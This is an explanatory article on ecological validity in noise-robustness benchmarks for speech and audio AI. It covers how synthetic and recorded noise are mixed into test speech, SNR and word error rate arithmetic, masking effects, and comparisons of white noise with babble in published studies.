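# Synthetic noise and natural sound mixtures in robustness benchmarks for speech and audio AI

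## What ecological validity means and how noise gets into a test

Noise-robustness benchmarks measure how well speech and audio AI works when other sounds compete with the target sound. Most of them add the competing sound by computer, which is cheap and lets anyone repeat the test. Their value depends on ecological validity, which is how far the results hold in the real conditions the test is meant to represent.

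Suppose a developer tests a voice assistant for primary-school classrooms by mixing white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency, into clean recordings of commands, and the assistant gets nearly all of them right. Good scores on such a test are easy to get. In *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of sound signals between robots, OpenAI's open speech recogniser Whisper got only 7.9% of characters wrong when computer-generated speech was played with white noise at about a third of the speech's power.

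In a real classroom, children talk over each other, chairs scrape, and the child giving the command may be at the far end of the room. Attia, Liu and Espy Wilson (2025), in *RealClass*, trained a recogniser on clean audiobook readings and tested it on recordings of real fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons, where its word error rate was about 41%. Training on real lessons, after extra preparation on unlabelled classroom audio, lowered the rate to 21%. The robot study and the classroom study used different recognisers and counted different units, so the difference between 8% and 41% does not measure what a white-noise test misses. The Pepper robot in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) often failed to understand pupils, partly because they paused mid-sentence to think, a problem that adding noise to a test would not have revealed.

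### One term, two meanings

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s. He used the term more narrowly than people do now, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the property of the world that the cue may indicate. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer judging another person's age. The observer cannot see age directly, only cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is how closely it correlates with age. How much the observer relies on it is a separate quantity, called cue utilisation, which can be high even when the cue is poor.

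Speech fluctuates in loudness a few times a second and a steady hiss does not, so slow fluctuations are a good cue to speech when the background is hiss. *Acoustic Realism of Clinical Speech-in-Noise Testing* (Goverts, Best and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that compares slow with fast fluctuations in each frequency band. Steady noise scores about −2 decibels and natural clean speech about 10 decibels. In a room full of talking children, the background also has slow fluctuations, so the cue loses most of its value.

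According to *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, another psychologist, Martin Orne, adapted the term to its present sense, the generalisation of experimental findings to the world outside the laboratory. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, recount Kenneth Hammond's objection that later writers had confused ecological validity with representative design, a different idea of Brunswik's. In representative design, a researcher first specifies the conditions to which the results should apply and then samples situations from them, much as a pollster samples people from a population. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the underlying rule that results generalise only to the circumstances or objects the researcher has sampled. He also complained that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'", since nobody has given it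 any properties from which to sample.

According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled their subjects carefully but picked their stimuli by hand. A noise benchmark with thousands of sentences and one café recording has a similar imbalance. "Works in classrooms" is also too vague a target until someone specifies whose speech, at what distance, and during which activity.

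*Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* defends both uses of the term, arguing that the validity of an experiment depends on the validity of its cues. The hiss example supports this. A white-noise test can mislead because a cue that is reliable in the test is unreliable in the room. Hammond's demand for a named target still applies, though, because a cue can be valid only relative to a particular environment.

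Another confusion, between looking realistic and predicting an outcome, does more practical damage. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, examined 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. The term never appeared in the body text of 44 papers, and another 37 used it without defining it. Of the rest, 15 used it to mean similarity to everyday conditions, which is a property of the method, and 11 used it to mean that results carry over to another setting, which is a property of the outcome. Pinson and colleagues propose replacing the term with "mundane realism" and "external validity", because using one term for both encourages readers to assume that mundane realism guarantees external validity.

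Research on human hearing gives reason to doubt that making a test more realistic makes it better at predicting everyday performance. In *Precision Audiometry and Ecological Validity*, the test that best tracked cochlear implant users' own reports of their hearing was among the least lifelike. It used single-syllable words in quiet, and its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the reports. In *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment*, Jorgensen, Werner and colleagues (2026) played recordings of places such as a café and a food court through a ring of loudspeakers to 51 young adults and measured how much noise each could tolerate. The participants then rated their understanding of speech in daily life for a week, by phone survey. Laboratory scores predicted the ratings only when the two backgrounds were of the same kind, which gives some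 support for matching them, but even then the laboratory measures explained only 1.1% of the variation. Most people rated their understanding highly everywhere, which left little variation to explain, but the result still gives little support for realism as a goal in itself. Banaji (1989) had warned psychologists that an obsession with lifelike methods could get in the way of real findings.

### Measuring noise and measuring error

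Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is speech power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0 dB when speech and noise have equal power, and about −3 dB when the noise has twice the power of the speech. Designers usually set the noise by its root-mean-square amplitude, which is the square root of its power. *MedSonor* (2026), a study of language models that listen to clinical audio, adds babble (many people talking at once) at 0.2 times the amplitude of the input. The power ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.2² = 25, and the SNR is 10 × log₁₀ 25 = 14.0 dB. At 0.6 times the amplitude, the ratio falls to 2.8 and the SNR to 4.4 dB. Both SNRs are averages over the whole clip.

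Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the correct text. A program lines the two up with the fewest possible edits, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a pupil says "open the book at page nine" and the assistant transcribes it as "open the book at page five". One substitution in six words gives a WER of 17%. If the pupil says "turn it off" and the assistant also picks up a neighbour's voice, it might write "turn it up can I have the red one". That is one substitution and six insertions, divided by the three words the pupil spoke, or 7 ÷ 3 = 233%. An assistant that wrote nothing would score 100%, which is better than the score of this one, even though this one got two of the three words right. Character and phoneme error rates use the same calculation for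 letters and speech sounds.

WER also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current transcription systems on dictated messages. Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on speech from a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom Scribe's WER rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left out words, while GPT-Live-Transcribe's rose only to 8.8%.

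### Five ways to build a noisy test

The least realistic method is to generate noise from a formula. Besides white noise, designers use pink noise, whose power falls as frequency rises, and brown noise, whose power falls faster and which sounds like a low rumble. *The Talking Robot* uses all three and treats pink and brown noise as models of machinery hum and ventilation. The designer can control the spectrum and level exactly and produce as much noise as the test needs. But such noise contains no distinct events, such as a door slamming or someone saying a word that a recogniser could mistake for part of the command.

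Recorded noise includes sound events that synthetic noise lacks. The simplest method adds a single recording, such as rain or a café, to clean speech at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). *MedSonor* mixes the same segments of babble into the same 100 inputs for every model, so no model gets an easier background. With this method, the results depend on which recordings the designer picked, and the speech still comes from a person talking in a quiet place.

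Adding several recorded noises at once produces a superimposed soundscape. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixes up to four environmental recordings into clean speech and describes this as "naturally superimposing" soundscapes. Here and elsewhere, "naturally" usually means that the sounds are natural but were recorded separately and mixed by a program, which trims or loops each clip to length, scales it and adds it to the speech. The designer chooses the sounds and can leave out the one that matters most. The RSA-Bench "Classroom" has a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking, but no chatter, while Attia and colleagues regard children's babble as the main difficulty of classroom speech. Separately recorded clips also lack the timing of a real scene, in which pupils hush when the teacher raises her voice. Each added sound also increases the noise power, so adding sounds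 without turning them down lowers the SNR as well as making the scene busier.

A more elaborate mixture simulates the room. A room impulse response is a measurement of how a room alters sound between a source and a microphone. Attia and colleagues measure it in rooms that exist only in a game engine. They play a tone that sweeps from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, record what arrives elsewhere in the room, and mathematically remove the sweep, which leaves the direct sound and its echoes. Convolution then makes a close recording sound distant by adding up a delayed and scaled copy of the speech for each echo. To produce the babble, 25 virtual pupils play recordings of real children.

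This gives the designer control over distance, position and echo, but the echoes may not match. The virtual babble already carried the echo of its own room, while the speech received its echo from a separate impulse response. A recogniser trained on speech with both the babble and the added echo did slightly worse on real lessons (32.8% WER) than one trained with the babble alone (32.5%), and Attia and colleagues suspect that the mismatched echoes were the cause. Schädler (2021), in *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments*, notes that the method also cannot represent movement that changes the path from talker to listener over time. He accepts this limit because the method cuts the preparation of test material from hours to seconds.

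*Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) describes a well-known collection that combines features of simulation and live recording. Researchers played audiobook speech and background noise aloud in furnished rooms and re-recorded them with twelve microphones. The recordings therefore contain real echoes, but the readers did not hear the noise while they were speaking.

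People change their loudness, pitch and articulation when they speak in noise. This is called the Lombard effect, and mixing in noise afterwards cannot produce it. Goverts and colleagues partly address this by using recordings of conversations in which the talkers heard recorded background noise over headphones. The talkers could respond to the noise without the microphone picking it up.

Live noisy recordings, in which people speak in the noisy place and nothing is added afterwards, contain the effect. They also keep the real room, movement and timing of events. But the designer gives up control, because there is no clean copy of the speech and no way to replay the same sentence at another level. Even the SNR is an estimate. *A Pyramid Recurrent Network for Predicting Crowdsourced Speech-Quality Ratings of Real-World Signals* (2020) draws on conversations from streets, cafeterias and a city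 bus, and has to use a microphone close to the mouth as a stand-in for clean speech. The resulting SNRs range from about −10 to 11 dB. Live recordings also have to be transcribed, and only 17 of the 2,128 lesson recordings in the collection that Attia and colleagues used have transcripts. CHiME-3, a speech recognition challenge, makes comparison easier by supplying both real recordings in noise and simulated versions.

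### Four questions of prediction

A test may predict one thing about real use and fail to predict another, so "is it ecologically valid?" needs breaking up.

A test at a single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can hardly predict the size of the error in a place where the noise varies. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) sorted recordings of children in real classrooms by their measured SNR. One recogniser's phoneme error rate was 14.6% where the SNR was above 25 dB and 40.6% where it was below 10 dB.

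Someone choosing between products needs only the correct ranking. Ranking agreement, the extent to which two tests put the same systems in the same order, can be high even when every error rate is wrong, but the order can also change as noise increases. On the sentence recordings in the same classroom study, the model that led in low noise (10.6% against 12.5%) trailed in high noise (30.0% against 26.8%). *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar reversal with added babble. In classifying spoken sentences as positive or negative, Gemini beat a pipeline of Whisper and a text model by 2.0 points on clean speech and lost to it by 5.6 points at 0 dB.

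The third question is how much a fix helps, such as training on noisy speech or speech enhancement, which tries to remove noise before the audio reaches the recogniser. At 0 dB, the robots' own system in *The Talking Robot* had a character error rate of 8.3%, against 35.8% for Whisper, but it had been trained on the same kinds of generated noise as the test. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain on a factory floor. There is reason for caution, because in *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) speech translation models trained with Gaussian noise, the usual form of white noise, did worse than models trained with recordings from twelve real environments. Fixes can also make recognition worse on real audio. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), a filter meant to keep only the teacher's voice reduced substitutions and insertions, but it removed so much of the teacher's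 speech that WER on English lessons rose from 16.0% to 21.3%.

Finally, systems with similar error rates can fail in different ways. Mansoor and colleagues also tested their systems on the re-recorded audiobook speech with babble in the room. Whisper and ElevenLabs had broadly similar error rates (62.5% and 66.6%), but Whisper mostly dropped words, while ElevenLabs more often wrote wrong ones. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. In a classroom, a child can repeat a command that the assistant missed, but the assistant may already have acted on one it misheard.

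## Why two noises at the same level can cause different errors

Two recordings can have the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) but leave a recogniser with very different amounts of usable speech. In *Read My Lips*, Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of interference to the same short video clips of people talking, all at an SNR of −5 dB. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 52.9% with a cafeteria recording, over 90% with a restaurant recording or six talkers mixed together, and 104.8% with one competing talker. On the clean clips, its WER was 8.5% for one collection and 13.0% for the other.

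An SNR sums power over the whole clip and all frequencies, so it doesn't reflect where in the spectrum the noise lies, when it occurs, whether it resembles speech, or how many sources produce it. All of these affect masking, which is the loss of speech information when another sound covers the speech or is confused with it.

### Overlap in frequency

Most of the power in speech comes from vowels and lies at low frequencies, but much of the information that distinguishes one consonant from another is at higher frequencies. The hiss of an "s", for example, is strongest above about 4 kHz.

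Suppose 80% of the speech power lies below 1 kHz, and white noise spreads evenly from 0 to 8 kHz. One eighth of the noise power (12.5%) then falls below 1 kHz and the other 87.5% above it. At 0 dB overall, the total powers are equal, so the SNR in each band depends only on these shares:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{below 1 kHz}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.125}\right) = +8.1 \text{ dB}$$

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{above 1 kHz}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.20}{0.875}\right) = -6.4 \text{ dB}$$

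Vowels, the hum of "m" and "n", and the buzz that separates "z" from "s" come through fairly well, but the noise covers "s", "sh", "f", "th", and the short bursts of air in "t" and "k". A listener may hear the vowel in "seat" clearly but be unable to tell the word from "sheet" or "feet".

Traffic noise does nearly the opposite. *The third 'CHiME' speech separation and recognition challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016) lists engines, brakes and tyres as the main noises in its street recordings, and engines produce mostly low-frequency sound. If 90% of the traffic's power lies below 1 kHz, the consonants end up 3 dB above the noise. Babble comes from voices, so its spectrum is close to that of the speech, and it masks both bands about equally.

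| Noise at 0 dB overall | Noise power below 1 kHz | SNR below 1 kHz | SNR above 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 12.5% | +8.1 dB | −6.4 dB |
| Traffic (assumed spectrum) | 90% | −0.5 dB | +3.0 dB |
| Babble | 80% | 0 dB | 0 dB |

White noise can therefore be a harder test than recorded traffic at the same SNR, even though it is less realistic. The bands in the table are crude because they average over a whole sentence, in which the vowels are much louder than the consonants. But losing high-frequency cues does seem to affect recognisers. *SimPhon Speech Test* (2025) tested a recogniser on speech in noise, with and without simulated hearing loss. The recogniser made some of the same confusions that people make when they lose high-frequency cues, as well as errors that are less typical of people.

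The noise spectrum explains part of the difference in errors between the cafeteria and the restaurant. Razlighi and colleagues measured how much of each recording's energy lay between 300 and 3,400 Hz, roughly the range that a traditional telephone carries. It was 39% for the cafeteria and 69% for the restaurant, so at equal total power the restaurant had 10 × log₁₀(69 ÷ 39) = 2.5 dB more noise in that range. They had to raise the SNR in the restaurant by 3.6 dB in one condition and 4.6 dB in another to bring Whisper's errors down to the cafeteria level. Energy in this band therefore explains about 70% of the difference in the first condition and a little over half in the second, and something else about the recordings must explain the rest.

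### Gaps in time

Intermittent noise leaves some of the speech untouched. Suppose a noise is on for a quarter of the time and has the same average power as the speech, so the overall SNR is 0 dB. While it is on, the noise must have four times the power of the speech, which makes the SNR −10 log₁₀ 4 ≈ −6 dB. The rest of the time, the speech is clean. A steady noise with the same average power would keep the SNR at 0 dB throughout.

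Which noise causes more errors depends on where its bursts fall. If one long burst covers "nine" in "open the book at page nine", the assistant loses the page number but receives the other five words clearly. If the same amount of noise arrives as many very short pulses, each may cover only part of a speech sound, and the rest may be enough to identify it. According to *Distinct neural encoding of glimpsed and masked speech in multitalker situations*, one of the first studies of interrupted speech found that one glimpse per speech sound was sufficient.

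The average also depends on where an editor cuts the recording. Suppose a four-second clip has equally loud speech throughout and a one-second burst of noise. Removing two seconds without noise doubles the average noise power and lowers the SNR by 3 dB, even though the burst is no louder and covers the same words.

Razlighi and colleagues varied how much of each 4.8-second clip the babble covered. Their own system, which combines audio with lip reading and a language model, had a WER of 10.1% on clean clips. Babble at −20 dB over a single word raised the WER to only 12.3%, while much weaker babble, at −5 dB, raised it to 27.1% when it covered the whole clip. Lip reading and context help this system fill in a lost word, so the loud burst would probably cause more errors in an audio-only recogniser.

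The glimpsing account of hearing explains how people use such gaps. It treats sound as small tiles, each covering a short time and a narrow range of frequencies. When the speech in a tile is strong enough relative to the noise, the listener gets a glimpse of it, and the listener works out the words from these glimpses. In the burst example, the listener gets glimpses at every frequency for three quarters of the time. In steady white noise, most glimpses are of low-frequency sounds.

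Cooke (2006), in *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise*, tested the glimpsing account with a speech recogniser that could work from incomplete input. He gave it consonants in twelve masking conditions and compared its answers with those of human listeners. The share of tiles that counted as glimpses predicted well how much of the speech people understood, and the glimpses alone contained enough information to identify the consonants. The model fitted the listeners closely when a glimpse required an SNR of about 8 dB within the tile, and also when it required only −5 to −2 dB, so the experiment supports glimpsing but does not settle how clear a tile has to be. The model lost more information than people did about voicing, the buzz that separates "z" from "s".

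In *Explaining intelligibility in speech-modulated maskers using acoustic glimpse analysis* (2018), the share and rate of glimpses together explained 49% of the variance in how well listeners understood individual sentences, leaving about half unexplained. Listeners also differ in how well they use the gaps. Adults understand speech better in interrupted noise than in steady noise, but *Masked Speech Recognition in School-Age Children* reports that children gain less than adults from the gaps in one or two competing voices.

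### Confusion with other speech

A competing voice can be very hard to ignore, even though it has plenty of gaps and would be one of the easier kinds of interference if only glimpsing mattered. Hearing researchers distinguish two kinds of masking. *Auditory Informational Masking* (Kidd and Conroy, 2023) defines energetic masking as one sound physically overpowering another and making it inaudible. In informational masking, the listener receives the information needed to understand the speech but cannot use it, for example because two voices are so alike that the listener cannot tell which voice said which words.

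Brungart (2001), in *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, played listeners a target phrase together with one competing phrase. They did best when the talkers were of different sexes and worst when the same person spoke both phrases. Below 0 dB SNR, making the target quieter usually made little difference, and in some cases it helped considerably. A quieter target is harder to hear, but the difference in loudness also helps listeners keep the two voices apart. Purely energetic masking could not produce that improvement.

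Brungart, Chang and colleagues separated the two kinds of masking in *Isolating the energetic component of speech-on-speech masking with ideal time-frequency segregation*. They had the target and the interference as separate signals, so a computer could compare them and keep only the time-frequency tiles in which the target was stronger. This removes most of the opportunity to confuse the voices, but it does not restore the parts of the target that the interference covered.

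*Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking* gives the ratio of target to competing speech that listeners needed to follow such glimpsed speech. With two competing talkers, this threshold was −30.6 dB, so listeners could follow a target with less than a thousandth of the power of the interference. They needed a stronger target in every condition when the mixtures were left unprocessed. Thresholds for these natural mixtures also depended heavily on whether the competing voices were male, ran backwards or came from a different place, but the same changes moved the threshold for glimpsed speech by less than 2 dB. The competing voices therefore covered almost the same amount of target speech in each case, so the differences between the natural mixtures must have come mainly from listeners confusing the voices.

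When Razlighi and colleagues added a competing talker at −5 dB SNR, one of Whisper's transcripts consisted of the other person's sentence. VisualVoice, a program that uses a speaker's face to separate that person's voice from others, lowered the WER from 104.8% to 20.7% on the clips it could process. Systems that used only the lips had WERs between 47% and 59%, so most of this improvement must have come from speech that was still present in the audio. In cafeteria babble at the same SNR, VisualVoice lowered the WER only from 52.9% to 41.8%, which suggests that the babble had destroyed more of the speech.

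For CHiME-3, Barker and colleagues chose café tables where the noise was loud but the microphones would not pick up other customers' conversations intelligibly. The recordings are live and contain real babble, but they are a poor test of whether a recogniser transcribes what someone at the next table says.

### Adding sources

When two sounds are independent, their powers add. Wherever one wave pushes in the same direction as the other they reinforce each other, and wherever they push in opposite directions they partly cancel, and over time these effects average out. Suppose *K* independent sources each have the same average power *P* as the speech. Their combined power is *KP*, so

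$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P}{KP}\right) = -10 \log_{10} K$$

Going from one source to four therefore lowers the SNR from 0 to −6 dB. It also fills in the gaps. If each source is on for a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are off at a given moment is 0.75 to the power *K*:

| Number of sources | SNR | Share of time with no noise |
|---|---|---|
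| 1 | 0 dB | 75% |
| 2 | −3.0 dB | 56% |
| 3 | −4.8 dB | 42% |
| 4 | −6.0 dB | 32% |

If errors rise as a benchmark adds sounds, as in the superimposed soundscapes of RSA-Bench, the result alone doesn't show whether the cause is the variety of sounds, the lower SNR or the loss of clean gaps. The designer can turn the sources down to hold the average SNR at 0 dB, but the gaps still shrink. With one source, the speech is clean for 75% of the time and at −6 dB for the rest. With four sources at a quarter of the power each, it is clean for 32% of the time, at 0 dB for 42%, at −3 dB for 21%, and lower for the remaining 5%. A recogniser that works well at 0 dB might make fewer errors with four sources, while one that needs clean speech would make more.

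Real sound sources are rarely independent. If all four always sounded together, the gaps would still make up 75% of the time, but the SNR during the bursts would be −12 dB at the original levels. A program that picks and overlays clips at random usually won't reproduce such patterns.

The number of talkers in babble affects how well people recognize speech, even when the SNR stays the same. In *Consonant identification in N-talker babble is a nonmonotonic function of N*, Simpson and Cooke (2005) asked listeners to identify consonants in babble with different numbers of talkers. Performance fell as talkers were added, stayed near its lowest from 6 to 128 talkers, and was better outside that range. In noise that rose and fell in loudness like the babble but contained no speech, performance declined gradually as the number of talkers increased, which fits the gradual loss of gaps. That loss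 doesn't fully explain the dip in real babble, and Simpson and Cooke discuss other possible explanations, including confusion with other people's speech sounds. Six-talker babble may therefore be close to the worst case for a listener, and a test description that specifies only "babble" is incomplete.

In the experiment on glimpsed speech, going from two competing talkers to four raised the threshold from −30.6 to −18.7 dB. Doubling the number of equally loud talkers adds only 3 dB of power, so most of the 11.9 dB increase must come from the added voices filling gaps where the speech would otherwise have been audible.

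### Measures that go beyond SNR

SNR is still useful. When Barker and colleagues compared the CHiME-3 systems' results with properties of the live recordings, they found strong evidence that errors depended on SNR, although they had warned that in real environments it would probably matter less than the noise's pattern in time and frequency or the talker's behaviour. The same noise usually causes more errors when it is louder. SNR works less well for comparing different noises, or for comparing noisy speech with speech that a program has cleaned up.

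A single SNR predicts human understanding poorly in such cases, so researchers have designed intelligibility measures that use more detail from the sound. The best known is short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which Cees Taal and colleagues published in 2011 for noisy speech that a program has altered by turning some time-frequency tiles up and others down. STOI splits clean and noisy versions of the same speech into frequency bands, tracks how the loudness of each band changes over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, and averages the correlations between the two versions. A 2016 extension, ESTOI, also compares patterns across frequency bands to deal with noise that fluctuates over time. Both measures need a clean copy of the speech, which is not available for a live noisy recording.

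Intelligibility measures such as ESTOI are imperfect guides too. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy speech and the output of five speech enhancement programs. The unprocessed speech had by far the lowest ESTOI score, 56% against 71–74% for the enhanced versions. But the listeners understood it best, getting 85.6% of the words right, against 69.0–81.2% after enhancement. Using ESTOI to decide whether to enhance the speech would have led to the wrong choice for these listeners.

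### Why a recogniser can fail where people do not

A measure that perfectly predicts human understanding could still mislead a benchmark designer, because recognisers and people handle noise differently. People have two ears and usually know whose voice to follow, whereas a recogniser often receives a single channel with no indication of which talker matters. Which sounds it can filter out also depends on its training audio.

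Recognisers used to be worse than people almost everywhere. Lippmann (1997) found that their error rates on quiet read speech were often more than ten times those of people, and that noise widened the difference. Today some do better than people in noise and others do worse. In the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, the recognisers Parakeet and Whisper Large v3 Turbo got 95.0% and 94.1% of the words right in noise, compared with 85.6% for people. QuartzNet, an older and much smaller recogniser, matched people on clean speech (94.6% against 95.1%) but got only 58.2% right in noise. On the same recordings at the same SNR, noise lowered QuartzNet's score by 36 percentage points and Parakeet's by 2. Enhancement raised QuartzNet's score by up to 14.5 points but lowered the scores of Parakeet, Whisper Large v3 Turbo and the human listeners.

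The type of noise also affects how machines compare with people. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners and speech recognisers in pub noise and in steady noise with the average spectrum of speech. According to UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in the steady noise but only equalled them in the pub noise. Echo can make machines do even worse relative to people. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured the SNR at which people and Whisper recognised half the words in German sentences. In reverberant rooms, with noise coming from a particular place, Whisper needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than people did.

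A single competing voice produces perhaps the clearest reversal between people and Whisper. Brungart, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Interactions between listening effort and masker type* that people usually understand speech better against one irrelevant talker than against noise at the same SNR. Whisper did far worse with the single talker than with the cafeteria noise. The comparison is somewhat unfair because participants in listening experiments normally know which voice to report, and Whisper had no such information. But a voice assistant in a classroom often lacks it too.

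People and recognisers also fill gaps differently. When a cough or a burst of noise replaces a speech sound, people often hear the word as complete, but they notice the gap if the replacement is silence. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, looked for a similar effect inside the recognisers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal representations how a speaker would have produced the altered sound, for instance with the lips or the tongue. Adding noise to the intact sound did the least damage, replacing the sound with silence did more, and replacing it with noise did the most. The order of the last two is the reverse of the human pattern. The test covered only four consonants, in 30 words and 30 invented words, but the result gives reason to doubt that recognisers treat a short burst of noise as people do.

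Listeners and recognisers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners but that its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially at low SNRs. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic sentences to people and recognisers against the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −10 dB, sighted listeners with normal hearing got 60% of the words right and Whisper got 55%. The people mostly left words out, while Whisper more often substituted or added words. The study was small and its figures are not fully consistent, but de Oliveira and colleagues also found that Whisper models omitted the fewest words and, at low SNRs, added the most. Whisper mostly dropped words in the room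 recordings of Mansoor and colleagues, however, so this tendency does not hold for every kind of noise.

Aldholmi's results also show that human listeners differ widely, so a claim that an SNR is "hard for people" needs to specify which people. At −10 dB, ten blind participants averaged 85%, while ten people with hearing loss, who had taken out their hearing aids, averaged 25%.

A designer can match noises by the errors they cause instead of by their SNR, but the match holds only for the system used to set it. Razlighi and colleagues adjusted the restaurant recording and the six-talker mixture until Whisper's average WER was almost the same as in the cafeteria, at 72–73%. They then ran DeepFilterNet3, a speech enhancement program, on all three before transcribing the result. The WER was about 81% for the cafeteria and the restaurant but 89% for the six talkers. The four methods that used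 the sound, including their own, still ranked in the same order against every background.

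## Experiments that set generated noise against recorded noise

A fair comparison of generated and recorded noise uses the same systems, speech and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for both. OpenAI's 2022 paper introducing Whisper included an early comparison of this kind, using white noise and pub noise. According to *Whisper-AT* (2023), Whisper was more robust than its counterparts in both. Testing with white noise alone would therefore have correctly identified Whisper as the most robust system in pub noise. However, Patman and Chodroff later found that Whisper's advantage over human listeners in steady noise disappeared in pub noise.

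*Whisper-AT* also gives a reason to doubt that this agreement extends to every noise. Everyday sounds, such as those in the ESC-50 collection of environmental recordings, could be identified more accurately from Whisper's internal representations than from those of the other recognisers in the comparison. Whisper therefore seems to keep track of background noise and adjust to it, rather than discard it early on. If it discarded the noise, the kind of noise would matter little. A recogniser that adjusts to noise may do best with the kinds it was trained on, so a good result in hiss is weaker evidence of how well it would work in a playground.

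### White noise, babble and a single talker at equal levels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, tested 11 open voice models from 2024 and 2025, including Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio. A speech synthesiser read out 300 general-knowledge questions in Mandarin, and an answer counted as right if it contained one of a list of accepted phrases. Li and colleagues then added white noise, a recording of babble, or one background talker at SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. Without noise, the models averaged 58.5% correct. The table gives their average accuracy at the four lowest SNRs:

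| SNR | White noise | Babble | One background talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 53.8% | 56.6% | 53.8% |
| 5 dB | 51.1% | 53.1% | 49.9% |
| 0 dB | 42.2% | 44.7% | 39.1% |
| −5 dB | 29.7% | 21.8% | 20.4% |

Whether white noise is harder than babble depends on the noise level. Ten of the 11 models did worse in white noise at 0 dB, but ten did worse in babble at −5 dB. Using white noise to estimate losses in babble would overestimate them by about 3 percentage points at 0 dB and underestimate them by 8 points at −5 dB. The order may reverse because white noise mainly masks consonants, while babble also masks vowels.

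The gaps at 0 dB are small for each model, 4 to 18 questions out of 300, and some could be due to chance. Several are much larger at −5 dB, where Kimi-Audio, for example, got 40.3% right in white noise and 24.3% in babble.

Results in white noise were better at predicting how the systems ranked with babble or a single talker. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the systems in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. At −5 dB, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.89 between white noise and babble, and 0.98 between white noise and the single talker. Mimo-Audio-Instruct came first and Qwen3-Omni second in both white noise and babble, but Kimi-Audio, third in white noise, swapped places in babble with StepAudio2-mini, which had been sixth.

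Much of this agreement arises because models with more knowledge tend to score higher with or without noise. Even the ranking on clean speech has a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking in babble. Ranking the models by how many points they lose when noise is added is a better check on robustness. On that measure, the correlation between white noise and babble at −5 dB drops to 0.66. White noise is therefore a fair guide to which model will score highest in babble, but a poorer guide to which will lose the most points.

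The benefit of speech enhancement also seems to depend on the type of noise. *A Phoneme-Scale Assessment of Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (2024) compared algorithms in white noise, babble, and speech-shaped noise, which is steady noise with the spectrum of speech. The algorithms performed about equally well in the two steady noises and worse in babble, although the babble mixtures also scored lower before enhancement. The researchers then used only the steady noises, which are easier to control, and suggested that speech-shaped noise could stand in for babble. Their results are evidence against using speech-shaped noise to predict how well enhancement will work in babble.

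Recorded sounds can also cause failures without covering the speech. Li and colleagues inserted recordings of coughs, sneezes, laughter and throat clearing before or after the questions, so every word stayed audible. All 11 models lost some accuracy. Most lost 3 points or fewer, but Kimi-Audio lost 9, more than twice what it lost to white noise at 5 dB. In one example, it identified the user's sneeze but didn't answer the question. A white-noise test would miss this type of failure at any volume, because white noise contains no distinct sounds like these for a model to respond to.

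### Added noise against recorded conversations

Babble mixed into speech by software only approximates a noisy room. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognisers on both added noise and recordings of real gatherings, so the two sets of results can be compared. The recognisers it tested are now at least two years old, but few benchmarks cover so many kinds of audio degradation.

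Shah and colleagues altered clean speech, mostly audiobooks and TED talks, in 114 ways, including noise, echo, filters, changes of speed and pitch, and deliberate attacks on the recogniser. They took recorded noise from four public collections, including ESC-50 and MUSAN. Their list of settings gives SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB for both white and recorded noise, but the main text gives 10 to 40 dB for recorded noise. The naturally noisy test sets came from dinner parties in the CHiME-6 collection and meetings in the AMI collection, both recorded with microphones worn by the speakers and with distant microphones in the room.

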